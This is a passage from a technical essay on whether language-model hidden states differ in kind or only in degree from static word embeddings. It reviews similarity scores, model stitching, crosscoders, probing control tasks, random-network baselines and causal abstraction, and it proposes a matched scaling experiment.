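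They then tried to predict the shifts in one model from those in another. For each new word, they measured how similar its shift in Qwen2.5-7B was to the shifts of other words. They predicted the word's shift in Llama 3.1 by averaging the other words' shifts in Llama 3.1, weighted by the similarities from Qwen. These predictions were better than predictions with shuffled weights for both the size and direction of the shift. The same was true for a Ministral and a Gemma model.

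This is stronger evidence of shared contextual processing than a high CKA, because it involves words held out from the fit. A natural next step would be to take the weights from word2vec instead of Qwen. If *road* and *street* shift alike because they have similar meanings, word2vec might supply weights that are nearly as good. In that case, the pattern among the shifts would not be new, although a static embedding would still lack the shifts themselves.

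How closely a model's shifts resembled those in Qwen2.5-32B, the most capable model in the set, correlated more strongly with the model's ability than with its size. The correlation was 0.78 with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and 0.31 with the number of parameters. With only 16 models in this analysis, the true correlation with size could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.2 and 0.7. A second measure, which compares the directions of the shifts, gave correlations of 0.81 with ability and 0.67 with size. Five of the 16 are also Qwen models, which have high scores for their size. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, scores 61 on MMLU, while Llama-2-13B scores 55. Similar training data could therefore explain part of the correlation with ability, and Hu and colleagues say that they cannot separate the effects of training data and ability.

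If models do become more alike as they improve, the weaker ones must lack something that the stronger ones share. That makes it harder to argue from convergence to continuity.

### What a similarity score can miss

A high score also leaves room for new information. Let *K* be the centred table of dot products for an old model. Suppose a new model keeps everything in *K* and adds a pattern that is uncorrelated with all the old ones, which contributes a table *E*. Then ⟨*K*, *E*⟩ = 0, and

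$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,K+E)=\frac{\langle K,K+E\rangle}{\lVert K\rVert\,\lVert K+E\rVert}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\lVert E\rVert^2/\lVert K\rVert^2}}$$

If *E* is a tenth the size of *K*, the score is 1/√1.01, or about 0.995. This happens if the old model has 100 equally strong patterns and the new model has one more. The extra pattern might record whether the key is in the box. A linear probe for this fact on the old model could do no better than guess, yet almost any researcher would describe the two representations as identical given that score.

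| New patterns added to 100 old ones | CKA |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 |
| 10 | 0.95 |
| 25 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.71 |

Even a model with twice as many patterns would score about 0.7, and most of Hu and colleagues' pairs scored higher. Real patterns vary in strength, and a weak new one would lower the score less than a strong one.

The CKA score can also fall when nothing new appears. Suppose one model has two equally strong, uncorrelated patterns, and another has the same two but with one stretched tenfold. Their CKA is about 0.71, although a linear probe can recover the same information from both models.

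### Moving features from small models to large ones

A more direct approach is to take a particular feature from a small model and look for it in a large one. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted linear maps (with an added constant) between the hidden states of small and large models from the same family. They could then run the lower layers of one model, use the map to convert the resulting hidden state, and pass it to the upper layers of the other. The table shows the average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better.

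| Pair | Small model | Large model | Small model's states, finished by the large one | Large model's states, converted to the small space and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.66 |

The upper layers of GPT-2 Medium can evidently use GPT-2 Small's hidden states, but the resulting predictions are no better than GPT-2 Small's own. Whatever gives the larger model its advantage is either missing from those states or present in a form that a linear map can't transfer.

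The GPT-2 result in the last column fits continuity better but doesn't establish it. Squeezing GPT-2 Medium's states from 1,024 dimensions into 768 and back makes its predictions only slightly worse, which shows that the states are compressible. It doesn't show that GPT-2 Small computes the same things, because the round trip uses a space of the smaller model's size but runs none of its layers. With Gemma, the only pair in the billions of parameters, the round trip leaves the 9B model predicting worse than the 2B model.

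Individual directions transfer fairly well. On eight classification tasks, a linear probe trained on the smaller Pythia model was about as accurate on the larger model's converted states as a probe trained directly on the larger model. Chen and colleagues also transferred *steering vectors*, which change a model's behaviour when added to its hidden states. Vectors from one Gemma model could make the other reply in a different language without an instruction to do so, but they worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others.

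Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, used a similar map to make Gemma 9B write about dogs with a vector from Gemma 2B. They suggest that every model's hidden states are a projection of one universal space. Their derivation assumes that the two models use the same features with the same strength, which someone who believes in new features would deny. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters can steer the 8-billion-parameter model. The method relies on similarities between the models' unembedding vectors, the fixed vectors they use to score each possible next token. This suggests to me that some of what transfers is close to the geometry of word embeddings. One could test this by checking whether word2vec's vector for *dog*, mapped into Gemma,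 steers it too.

These experiments mostly test whether features of the small model also exist in the large one, so they would miss a feature that exists only in the large model. A linear map from 768 dimensions can also reach only a 768-dimensional subspace of GPT-2 Medium's space, so it can't be used to find features outside it.

Chen and colleagues have some evidence about which features transfer poorly between model sizes. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that expresses each hidden state as the sum of a few features from a long learned list. To classify the features, they had another model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content, turning "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" into "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". A feature that responds to the last comma in a list still responds after the change, but one that responds to food doesn't. The structural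 features transferred consistently from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Medium, while the content features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for increasingly specific meanings, which seems more like a difference in degree.

### Translation without a dictionary

Some representations are so alike that a program can learn to translate between them without matched examples. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, using models that turn a whole text into one vector. Their program, vec2vec, is trained on vectors from two models for different texts. One network translates the vectors, while others learn to distinguish the translations from real vectors. After training, the translated vector for a passage from Wikipedia or a search query was closest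 to the correct one of 8,192 vectors at least 82 per cent of the time.

Dar (2025) showed in *mini-vec2vec* that a simpler method is enough. It groups each model's vectors into clusters, which probably correspond to recurring topics, and matches clusters across models by comparing the similarities among clusters within each model. It then fits a near-rotation from one space to the other and refines it. The method needs 60,000 texts instead of two million and works as well or better. If little more than a rotation connects the spaces, they must be very similar in shape.

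But all of Jha and colleagues' models are transformers, so their agreement doesn't show that transformers share structure with word2vec. Picking the right text also doesn't require an exact translation. A translation with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its target, which is typical in their tests, leaves 36 per cent of the squared length unexplained. On hospital records, which differ a lot from the training texts, accuracy for one pair of models fell from 84 per cent to 1 per cent.

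This kind of translation also works with older models. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017), Conneau, Lample and colleagues used the same adversarial idea to rotate one language's fastText embeddings onto another's. Without a dictionary, this found a correct English translation for 83 per cent of Spanish words and 31 per cent of Chinese ones. English–Italian accuracy was much higher with embeddings trained on Wikipedia in both languages than with an older set trained on other web text. They attribute most of that difference to the corpora, which fits the idea that matching co-occurrence statistics produce matching shapes. Static embeddings thus had a "universal geometry" before large language models existed. To test translation across generations of models, one could try to translate averaged word2vec vectors into the space of a transformer.

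### Features that only one model has

A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder used to find differences between two models. It has one list of features for both models, with a separate vector for each feature in each model. If a feature's vector has zero length in one model, the feature belongs only to the other.

In practice, this almost never happens. Training rewards features that help reconstruct both models, so a standard crosscoder tends to find shared ones. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) therefore reserves part of the list for each model. On artificial data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive, this version recovered more of the exclusive ones than the standard crosscoder but also produced more false positives.

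Researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model. One feature found only in Qwen controlled whether the model repeated the Chinese Communist Party's positions on subjects like Tiananmen Square. Llama had its own exclusive feature for American exceptionalism. When the researchers used a linear map to move either feature to the other model, it had almost no effect.

Jiralerspong and Bricken set the number of exclusive features, at 5 per cent of the list in the main experiments, so it doesn't measure how different the models are. Most of the features in the reserved part did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. They also point out that only the representation is exclusive. Llama can still have the concept of agreeing with the Party, even though it has no single direction that matches Qwen's.

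Both models have 8 billion parameters, so comparing them doesn't show how size affects features. The method could be useful for comparing a small model with a large one, but the result would depend on the choice of crosscoder. A standard crosscoder would tend to miss new features, while the modified one would always have capacity for some.

### Abrupt learning

Other researchers look for novelty in the timing of learning. If an ability appears suddenly, something new may have formed.

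The best-known example is the *induction head*, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If a text contains "Mr Dursley" and later "Mr", the head finds what followed the earlier "Mr" and raises the probability of "Dursley". It depends on a head in an earlier layer, which adds information about the previous token to each hidden state. The induction head then finds a state whose previous token matches the current one. Catherine Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that induction heads form during a short period early in training, when models also become much better at using earlier text. This happened in models with two or more layers but not in models with one.

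Induction heads work even on random tokens. When a text repeats a random sequence, a token's hidden state can reveal which token comes next, but its fixed vector can't, because that pairing exists only in this text. So induction heads produce a difference in kind for a probe that reads one vector, and they do so in very small models as well as larger ones. Here, models of different sizes share a structure because all of them do something word2vec can't.

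Models can also learn grammar quickly. In 2023, Angelica Chen and colleagues found that the training error of a BERT model dropped sharply when its attention heads began to follow grammatical links, and that its scores on grammar tests jumped soon afterwards. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) reports that Pythia-1B's accuracy on subject–verb agreement was near 50 per cent, or chance, after 128 million tokens of training and above 90 per cent after 4 billion. The change took less than 2 per cent of the training run, but the amount of training text grew about thirtyfold in that time, so whether it looks sudden depends on whether the text is plotted on a linear or a logarithmic scale. The model also learned agreement in stages, mastering irregular plurals before sentences in which a clause separates the subject from its verb.

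Bayazit and colleagues used crosscoders to compare versions of the model from different points in training. At 1 billion tokens, the features that mattered for agreement included detectors for word fragments such as "-ists". By 4 billion, they included a detector for plural nouns that refer to people. The model's features had become more abstract, which is more informative than the speed of the change.

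A sudden change is, on its own, weak evidence of a difference in kind. The approximation of word2vec that Karkada, Simon and colleagues solved learns in steps, and each step only adds another part of the same co-occurrence table.

### Simple statistics first

Language models seem to learn simple statistics before complicated ones. Nora Belrose and colleagues reported in 2024 that Pythia models get better early in training at predicting text generated from the frequencies of single tokens and adjacent pairs, then get worse at it as they learn more complex patterns. This supports the view that learning is continuous, with a language model first learning roughly what word2vec learns and then building on it.

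Token embeddings show a similar pattern. Papadimitriou and Prince tracked the embeddings of Pythia-12B through training and found that their agreement with human ratings of word similarity settled within the first 10,000 of about 143,000 steps. Their agreement with grammatical categories mostly peaked by about 15 per cent of training. The embeddings kept changing long afterwards, as words of similar frequency moved closer together and rare nouns moved towards their plurals.

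But contextual abilities and word vectors apparently develop together, rather than word meanings coming first and context later. Pythia trained on 300 billion tokens, or about two million per step, so 10,000 steps is about 21 billion tokens. Pythia-1B had learned most of subject–verb agreement by 4 billion tokens. However, the two models differ in size, and the two measures aren't directly comparable.

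### Jumps with scale

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected many tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeeded. They called such abilities *emergent*. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps in performance come from the way researchers score the answers.

Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and a model gets credit only if all of them are right. If it gets each token right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole answer right 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 90 per cent per token the figure is 35 per cent, and at 99 per cent it is 90 per cent. Steady improvement in per-token accuracy therefore looks like a sudden jump when only whole answers are scored.

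This is a good objection to the claim that abilities appear suddenly, but it doesn't show that nothing new appears. On the matching-cards task, a linear probe on static embeddings can be right about at most three of the four colour combinations, or 75 per cent. If accuracy with the same type of probe rose smoothly from 50 to 95 per cent as language models got larger, there would be no jump, but the larger models would still have passed the limit for static embeddings.

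The objection also doesn't cover every case. Ravulapalli and Chadha's probe for binding chose among six tasks, so the length of the answer played no role, yet it succeeded only in the larger models of the Pythia family. They tested no models between 410 million and 1 billion parameters, so the rise might be steep rather than sudden. Either way, the probe could read something from the larger models' hidden states that it couldn't read from the smaller models', even though all the models trained on the same text in the same order.

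### Same shape, different content

Similarity scores can't show exactly what two models represent, partly because they don't measure how the models use their vectors. Two models could both arrange European cities along a line from Athens to Oslo, but one might use the line to answer questions about latitude and the other to answer questions about climate.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* draws on a philosophical tradition that ties a state's content to its function, including how the rest of the system uses it. Some versions of this view require an evolutionary history, which language models lack. These versions also struggle to explain how thoughts could have content for Swampman, Donald Davidson's imaginary double of a living person, created by accident when lightning strikes. In Nicholas Shea's version, function can also come from learning, so Swampman's thoughts would have no settled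 content at first but could gain it as he learned from success and failure. On that view, a language model's states could have content too, and identifying it would require studying how later layers use those states.

The months form a circle in both word2vec and Gemma, but word2vec uses its vectors only to score pairs of words, while Gemma has further layers that could use the circle for something else. So the matching shape doesn't show that the two circles have the same content. By the same reasoning, a new shape in a large model wouldn't be enough to show that the model represents something new.

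### Where a break could lie

Convergence does support using findings from a small language model as a guide to a larger one with similar training, since the two often share their strongest patterns and many individual features. Such models also resemble each other more than they resemble word2vec or GloVe. If there is a difference in kind, much of it may therefore appear when models begin to process context, as induction heads in two-layer models suggest. Comparisons among large models would not reveal it, because they all process context.

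It is less clear whether small and large language models also differ in kind. The binding results suggest they do, and high similarity scores can't rule it out. Conditional probing would be a better test, with the small model's hidden states as the baseline instead of static embeddings. If adding the large model's states improves the prediction of some property, and the improvement remains after the small model gets more training, then the large model's states contain information that the probe can't extract from the small model's.

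## Which criteria can present methods test?

A similarity score can be close to 1 whether or not a larger model contains anything new, so we can't use a high score to distinguish a difference in kind from one in degree. We can check probes and causal interventions the same way, by asking what results they would give if hidden states were only better static embeddings.

### Control tasks

A probe that gets 97 per cent of parts of speech right may have found them in the hidden states, or it may have recognised each word and memorised its usual tag. To test for memorisation, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word a random tag from the 45 in their tag set, so *dog* might always be tagged as a preposition. They then trained the same type of probe to predict the random tags. A probe can succeed at this *control task* only by recognising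 words and remembering their tags. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

The table shows their results for the first contextual layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
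| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger neural network scores a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real tags, but it is also far better at memorising random tags, so its high score is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

Control tasks also have problems. Pimentel and colleagues object that a control task gives *love* the same random tag everywhere, although in real text it can be a noun or a verb, so the best model for the task is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that selectivity would rank its prompt-based probe as the least selective, while its other tests suggested the opposite. It questions the assumption that only the probe can contribute to success on random tags, not the representation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes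 to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. A probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated description gets a worse score.

Selectivity also can't show whether two representations differ in kind. A linear probe on static embeddings could predict the real tags of most words well but fail to memorise random tags for tens of thousands of them, so its selectivity would also be high. High selectivity shows that the probe is suitably limited, but not that the hidden states contain anything static embeddings lack.

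A control can also test a specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will rescue a direct answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. To test for this, one control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers outperform this control.

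A probe on static embeddings may succeed only because the word alone predicts the answer. Researchers can rule this out by balancing the test so that each word appears equally often with each answer. A probe that sees only one word's fixed vector then performs at chance.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Even on a balanced test, a score above chance could come from the network's design rather than its training. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's fixed word vectors through an untrained recurrent layer. A linear probe then identified 96.3 per cent of parts of speech correctly, compared with 96.6 per cent for ELMo's second contextual layer. The gap was larger for predicting which word each word depends on, with 79.9 per cent for the untrained layer and 84.5 per cent for ELMo's second.

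Sparse autoencoders, which split hidden states into a long list of features, have a similar weakness. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomly weighted versions of the same models. A language model then explained each feature using texts that activated it. Each explanation's score measured how well a language model could use it to tell correctly marked tokens from incorrectly marked ones.

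In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Explanations scored near chance only when Heap and colleagues replaced the token embeddings with fresh noise at every occurrence, so that the same word got a different vector each time. Random layers apparently preserve enough of each token's identity to produce easily explained features, such as "responds to the word *river*". Hidden states could therefore score high even if they were just scrambled static embeddings.

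Another measure did separate the trained networks from the random ones. In the trained networks, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while in the random ones they kept responding to only one or a few. This is good evidence of learning, but a word2vec direction that picks out animals would also respond to many words. Trained and random networks may also be harder to tell apart on language than on other data. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which sparse autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones.

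*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper gives a similar example in which a probe predicts the sentiment of film reviews with some success from a randomly initialised BERT. It recommends a range of baselines, including partly trained networks and networks with only some blocks randomised, because each rules out a different explanation.

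One of Heap and colleagues' variants seems to me the most useful for the dispute about degree and kind. It keeps the trained token embeddings and randomises every layer above them, so its hidden states contain what those fixed vectors supply plus whatever random mixing adds. If a trained model does no better than this variant on a test, the test can't show that training produced a new kind of representation.

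### Similarity after shuffling the words

A change in a similarity score can be more informative than the score itself. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measured how well the distances between 750 sentences in one language model correlated with those in another. The correlation was 0.47 when both models read the original sentences, 0.44 when one read paraphrases, and 0.22 when one read the original words in scrambled order.

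Averaged static vectors would give a different pattern. Scrambling a sentence doesn't change the average, so the score would stay the same, while a paraphrase uses different words and could lower it. More training might make synonyms nearly identical, but it could never make a paraphrase closer to the original than the scrambled version is. The models' first layers behaved more like averaged vectors, with scrambled sentences scoring higher than paraphrases.

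There is also no reason to expect an untrained network to favor paraphrases, so this test is better than most. But scrambled text is unlike the models' normal input and might disrupt their processing in general. Swapping the subject and object would change the meaning without that problem.

### Swapping the variables of an algorithm

*Causal abstraction* tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Researchers match parts of the network to the algorithm's variables, then change both in corresponding ways and check whether the outputs still agree.

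*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a harder version of the same-different task. Each input is two pairs of items, and the answer is "yes" if the items match in both pairs or differ in both pairs. The proposed algorithm judges whether the items in each pair match, then compares the two judgements.

| Run | First pair | Second pair | Answer |
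|---|---|---|---|
| Base: circle, circle; star, moon | same | different | no |
| Source: circle, square; star, star | different | same | no |
| Base, with the first judgement from the source | different | different | yes |

To test a network, researchers copy the part that supposedly holds the first judgement from the source run into the base run. The network should then answer "yes", although it answered "no" to both original inputs. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines *interchange intervention accuracy* as the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree.

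Researchers rarely know in advance which part of a network to swap. Geiger and colleagues report that in a small network trained on this task, no group of neurons matched the judgements, but a rotation of the hidden states revealed them. *Distributed alignment search* learns such a rotation. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the method, it rotates both hidden states, swaps some of their coordinates, and rotates the result back:

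$$h'=R^{-1}\big(P\,R\,h_{\text{source}}+(I-P)\,R\,h_{\text{base}}\big)$$

Here *R* is the rotation, *P* keeps the swapped coordinates and sets the rest to zero, and *I* leaves a vector unchanged. Training adjusts only *R*, not the network, to make the network's answers match the algorithm's. The swaps of binding tags in LLaMA-30B were a simpler version that used averages instead of a learned rotation.

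### When every algorithm fits

The definition of causal abstraction allows maps other than rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proved that with no limit on the map, almost any network matches almost any algorithm for the same task.

The main condition is that different inputs never produce the same hidden state, which Nikolaou and colleagues proved for GPT-type models. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify the input from the hidden state, compute the algorithm's variable, and put it in the coordinates that the experiment swaps. After the swap, the map can produce a hidden state that makes the network give the required answer. The remaining conditions are fairly mild, such as that the network solves the task and is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables.

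In practice, the match can be perfect even when the network can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues gave Pythia models sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with *Juana*. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. With a neural network as the map, interchange intervention accuracy was 100 per cent on models with random weights. Linear maps came close to that only on the fully trained model, and over the course of training their accuracy roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task.

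The same problem arose with the program that reads GloVe vectors and runs Llama-2 on them. The claim that the model binds attributes by comparing tags is therefore incomplete, because with unrestricted maps it would also be true of an untrained network. A testable version would specify the layer, the type of map and the number of coordinates swapped. It would also require the map to work on names that weren't used to fit it, and the same procedure to fail on an untrained network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for example, allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector, so they can't amplify a weak signal into a strong one.

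It is important to test a map on names that were not used to fit it. When Sutter and colleagues did this, their map did badly. Geiger and colleagues accept that loose maps make it easy for a network to count as implementing an algorithm, but argue that a good explanation must also predict new cases. For example, a child who uses this algorithm to compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces should also be able to compare pairs of arrows.

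Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even a rotation may learn some of the task. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under interventions doesn't show where in a network each variable is represented.

With suitable restrictions, the mango sentences are a reasonable test of a difference in kind. Identifying the giver requires checking whether two names match, and no linear readout of the names' fixed vectors can always do this. If hidden states were only better static embeddings, a rotation fitted on some names should not give accurate swaps on others.

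### A matched comparison

For lasting facts such as latitude, we still lack an experiment that scales up static embeddings. Barenholtz acknowledges that the comparison with Llama-2 can't separate the effects of corpus size, training objective, architecture, context and number of dimensions.

Some studies have matched part of the training. *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models* (2021) retrained word2vec on the same Wikipedia text it used to extract static vectors from BERT and other models, because the public GloVe vectors were trained on about 650 times as much text. *What do you mean, BERT?* (2019) trained word2vec on a collection of books, split into tokens as BERT does. Arora and colleagues varied the number of labelled examples but compared 768-dimensional BERT vectors with 300-dimensional GloVe vectors from a different corpus. None of these studies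 scaled up the static embeddings until scores stopped improving.

A full comparison would train four models on the same text, with the same tokens and the same vector length:

- **Word2vec:** predicts nearby words from one fixed vector.
- **Additive predictor:** predicts the next token from the sum of the earlier tokens' fixed vectors, each multiplied by a matrix that depends on its distance.
- **Fixed-attention transformer:** has the usual layers, but its attention weights depend only on position.
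- **Ordinary transformer:** has attention weights that also depend on the words.

The additive predictor has almost the same objective as a language model, but it can combine words only by addition. The fixed-attention transformer can also combine them non-linearly, though its attention doesn't depend on which words it is given. Researchers would train each model several times, varying the vector length and using samples of, say, 1, 10 and 100 billion tokens. They would then run the same linear probes on all of them, using balanced tests and names or phrases the probes had not seen.

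Suppose word2vec's R² for latitude was 0.50, 0.60 and 0.65 on the three samples. If each tenfold increase in text kept adding half as much as the last, the score would never exceed 0.70, well below Llama-2-7B's 0.88. If the third score was instead 0.70, and each tenfold increase kept adding 0.10, word2vec would reach 0.88 at about 6 trillion tokens, and the difference would be one of degree. Three points are too few to choose between these curves with confidence, so a real experiment would need more.

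If hidden states are an elaboration of word embeddings, word2vec should keep closing the gap on latitude, word similarity and the circle of months, and the additive predictor should recover much of what context adds. If hidden states are different in kind, both should level off well below the ordinary transformer. Averaged fixed vectors must fail at binding on either view, so that result would only confirm that the experiment works. The fixed-attention transformer would be more informative, because nobody has proved what it can't learn here.

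### What could go wrong

A curve can flatten because the corpus is too small, even if the method has not reached its limit. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) studies a simple model of word pairs in which part of the error depends on the size of the vocabulary relative to the number of tokens. Longer vectors alone don't necessarily remove that part.

Adding dimensions can even make vectors worse. *Understand Functionality and Dimensionality of Vector Embeddings* (2018) used tables of word-pair statistics in place of the trained models to calculate the best vector length for the 10,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia, which was 391 for word2vec and 255 for GloVe. Beyond those lengths, extra dimensions add more noise than information, so longer vectors need a larger corpus.

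Performance also levels off at different amounts of text for different tasks. *Evaluating Word Embedding Hyper-Parameters for Similarity and Analogy Tasks* (2018) found that fewer than 800,000 tokens were almost enough for word similarity, while performance on analogies kept improving with more text.

Using the same tokens for every model is somewhat unfair to word2vec. Pythia splits 97 per cent of Barenholtz's names into several tokens, which its layers can combine, but word2vec would have to average the vectors of meaningless fragments. Whole words would suit word2vec better, so the experiment should include both tokenizations.

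The amount of computation is manageable. At word2vec's original speed, one machine could process Pythia's 300 billion tokens of training text in about three days. Checkpoints from Pythia's training are available, including the untrained starting point, so only the two intermediate models would take a lot of computation to train. The most capable models are harder to test because their developers don't publish the training text, so outsiders can't match it.

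### Tests for each criterion

The deciding observations in the table are ones we would not expect if hidden states were only better static embeddings.

| Criterion | Deciding observation | Best available test | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Hidden states add usable information about a word's sense or role, and training increases it | Conditional probing on trained and untrained networks | Even random layers give each text its own hidden states |
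| Syntax | Distances follow the sentence's structure when the same words change roles | Structural probe on rearranged sentences, compared with random layers over trained embeddings | Most links join neighbouring words |
| World property | Static embeddings level off below the language model as text and dimensions grow together | Static baseline with matched training | Unequal corpora, and names that are hard to identify |
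| World state | A linear probe finds a fact that no sentence states, and changing it changes the answer | Stories about swapped boxes, followed by a causal intervention | Shortcuts such as the last place mentioned |
| Composition | A linear probe correctly classifies new phrases whose meaning depends on two words jointly | Balanced phrases such as "not tedious", with unseen adjectives | A readout that combines the words itself |
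| Binding | Hidden states identify the right pair when every word is equally common with every answer | Swaps with a linear map, tested on unseen names | Position in the list |
| Geometry | A shape fits the current text better than mixed fixed vectors do, and the model uses it | Moving hidden states along the shape, with a mixing baseline | Co-occurrence within the prompt |
| Convergence | A large model's states add information that a small model's still lack after more training | Conditional probing with the small model as the baseline | Differences in vector length and choice of layer |
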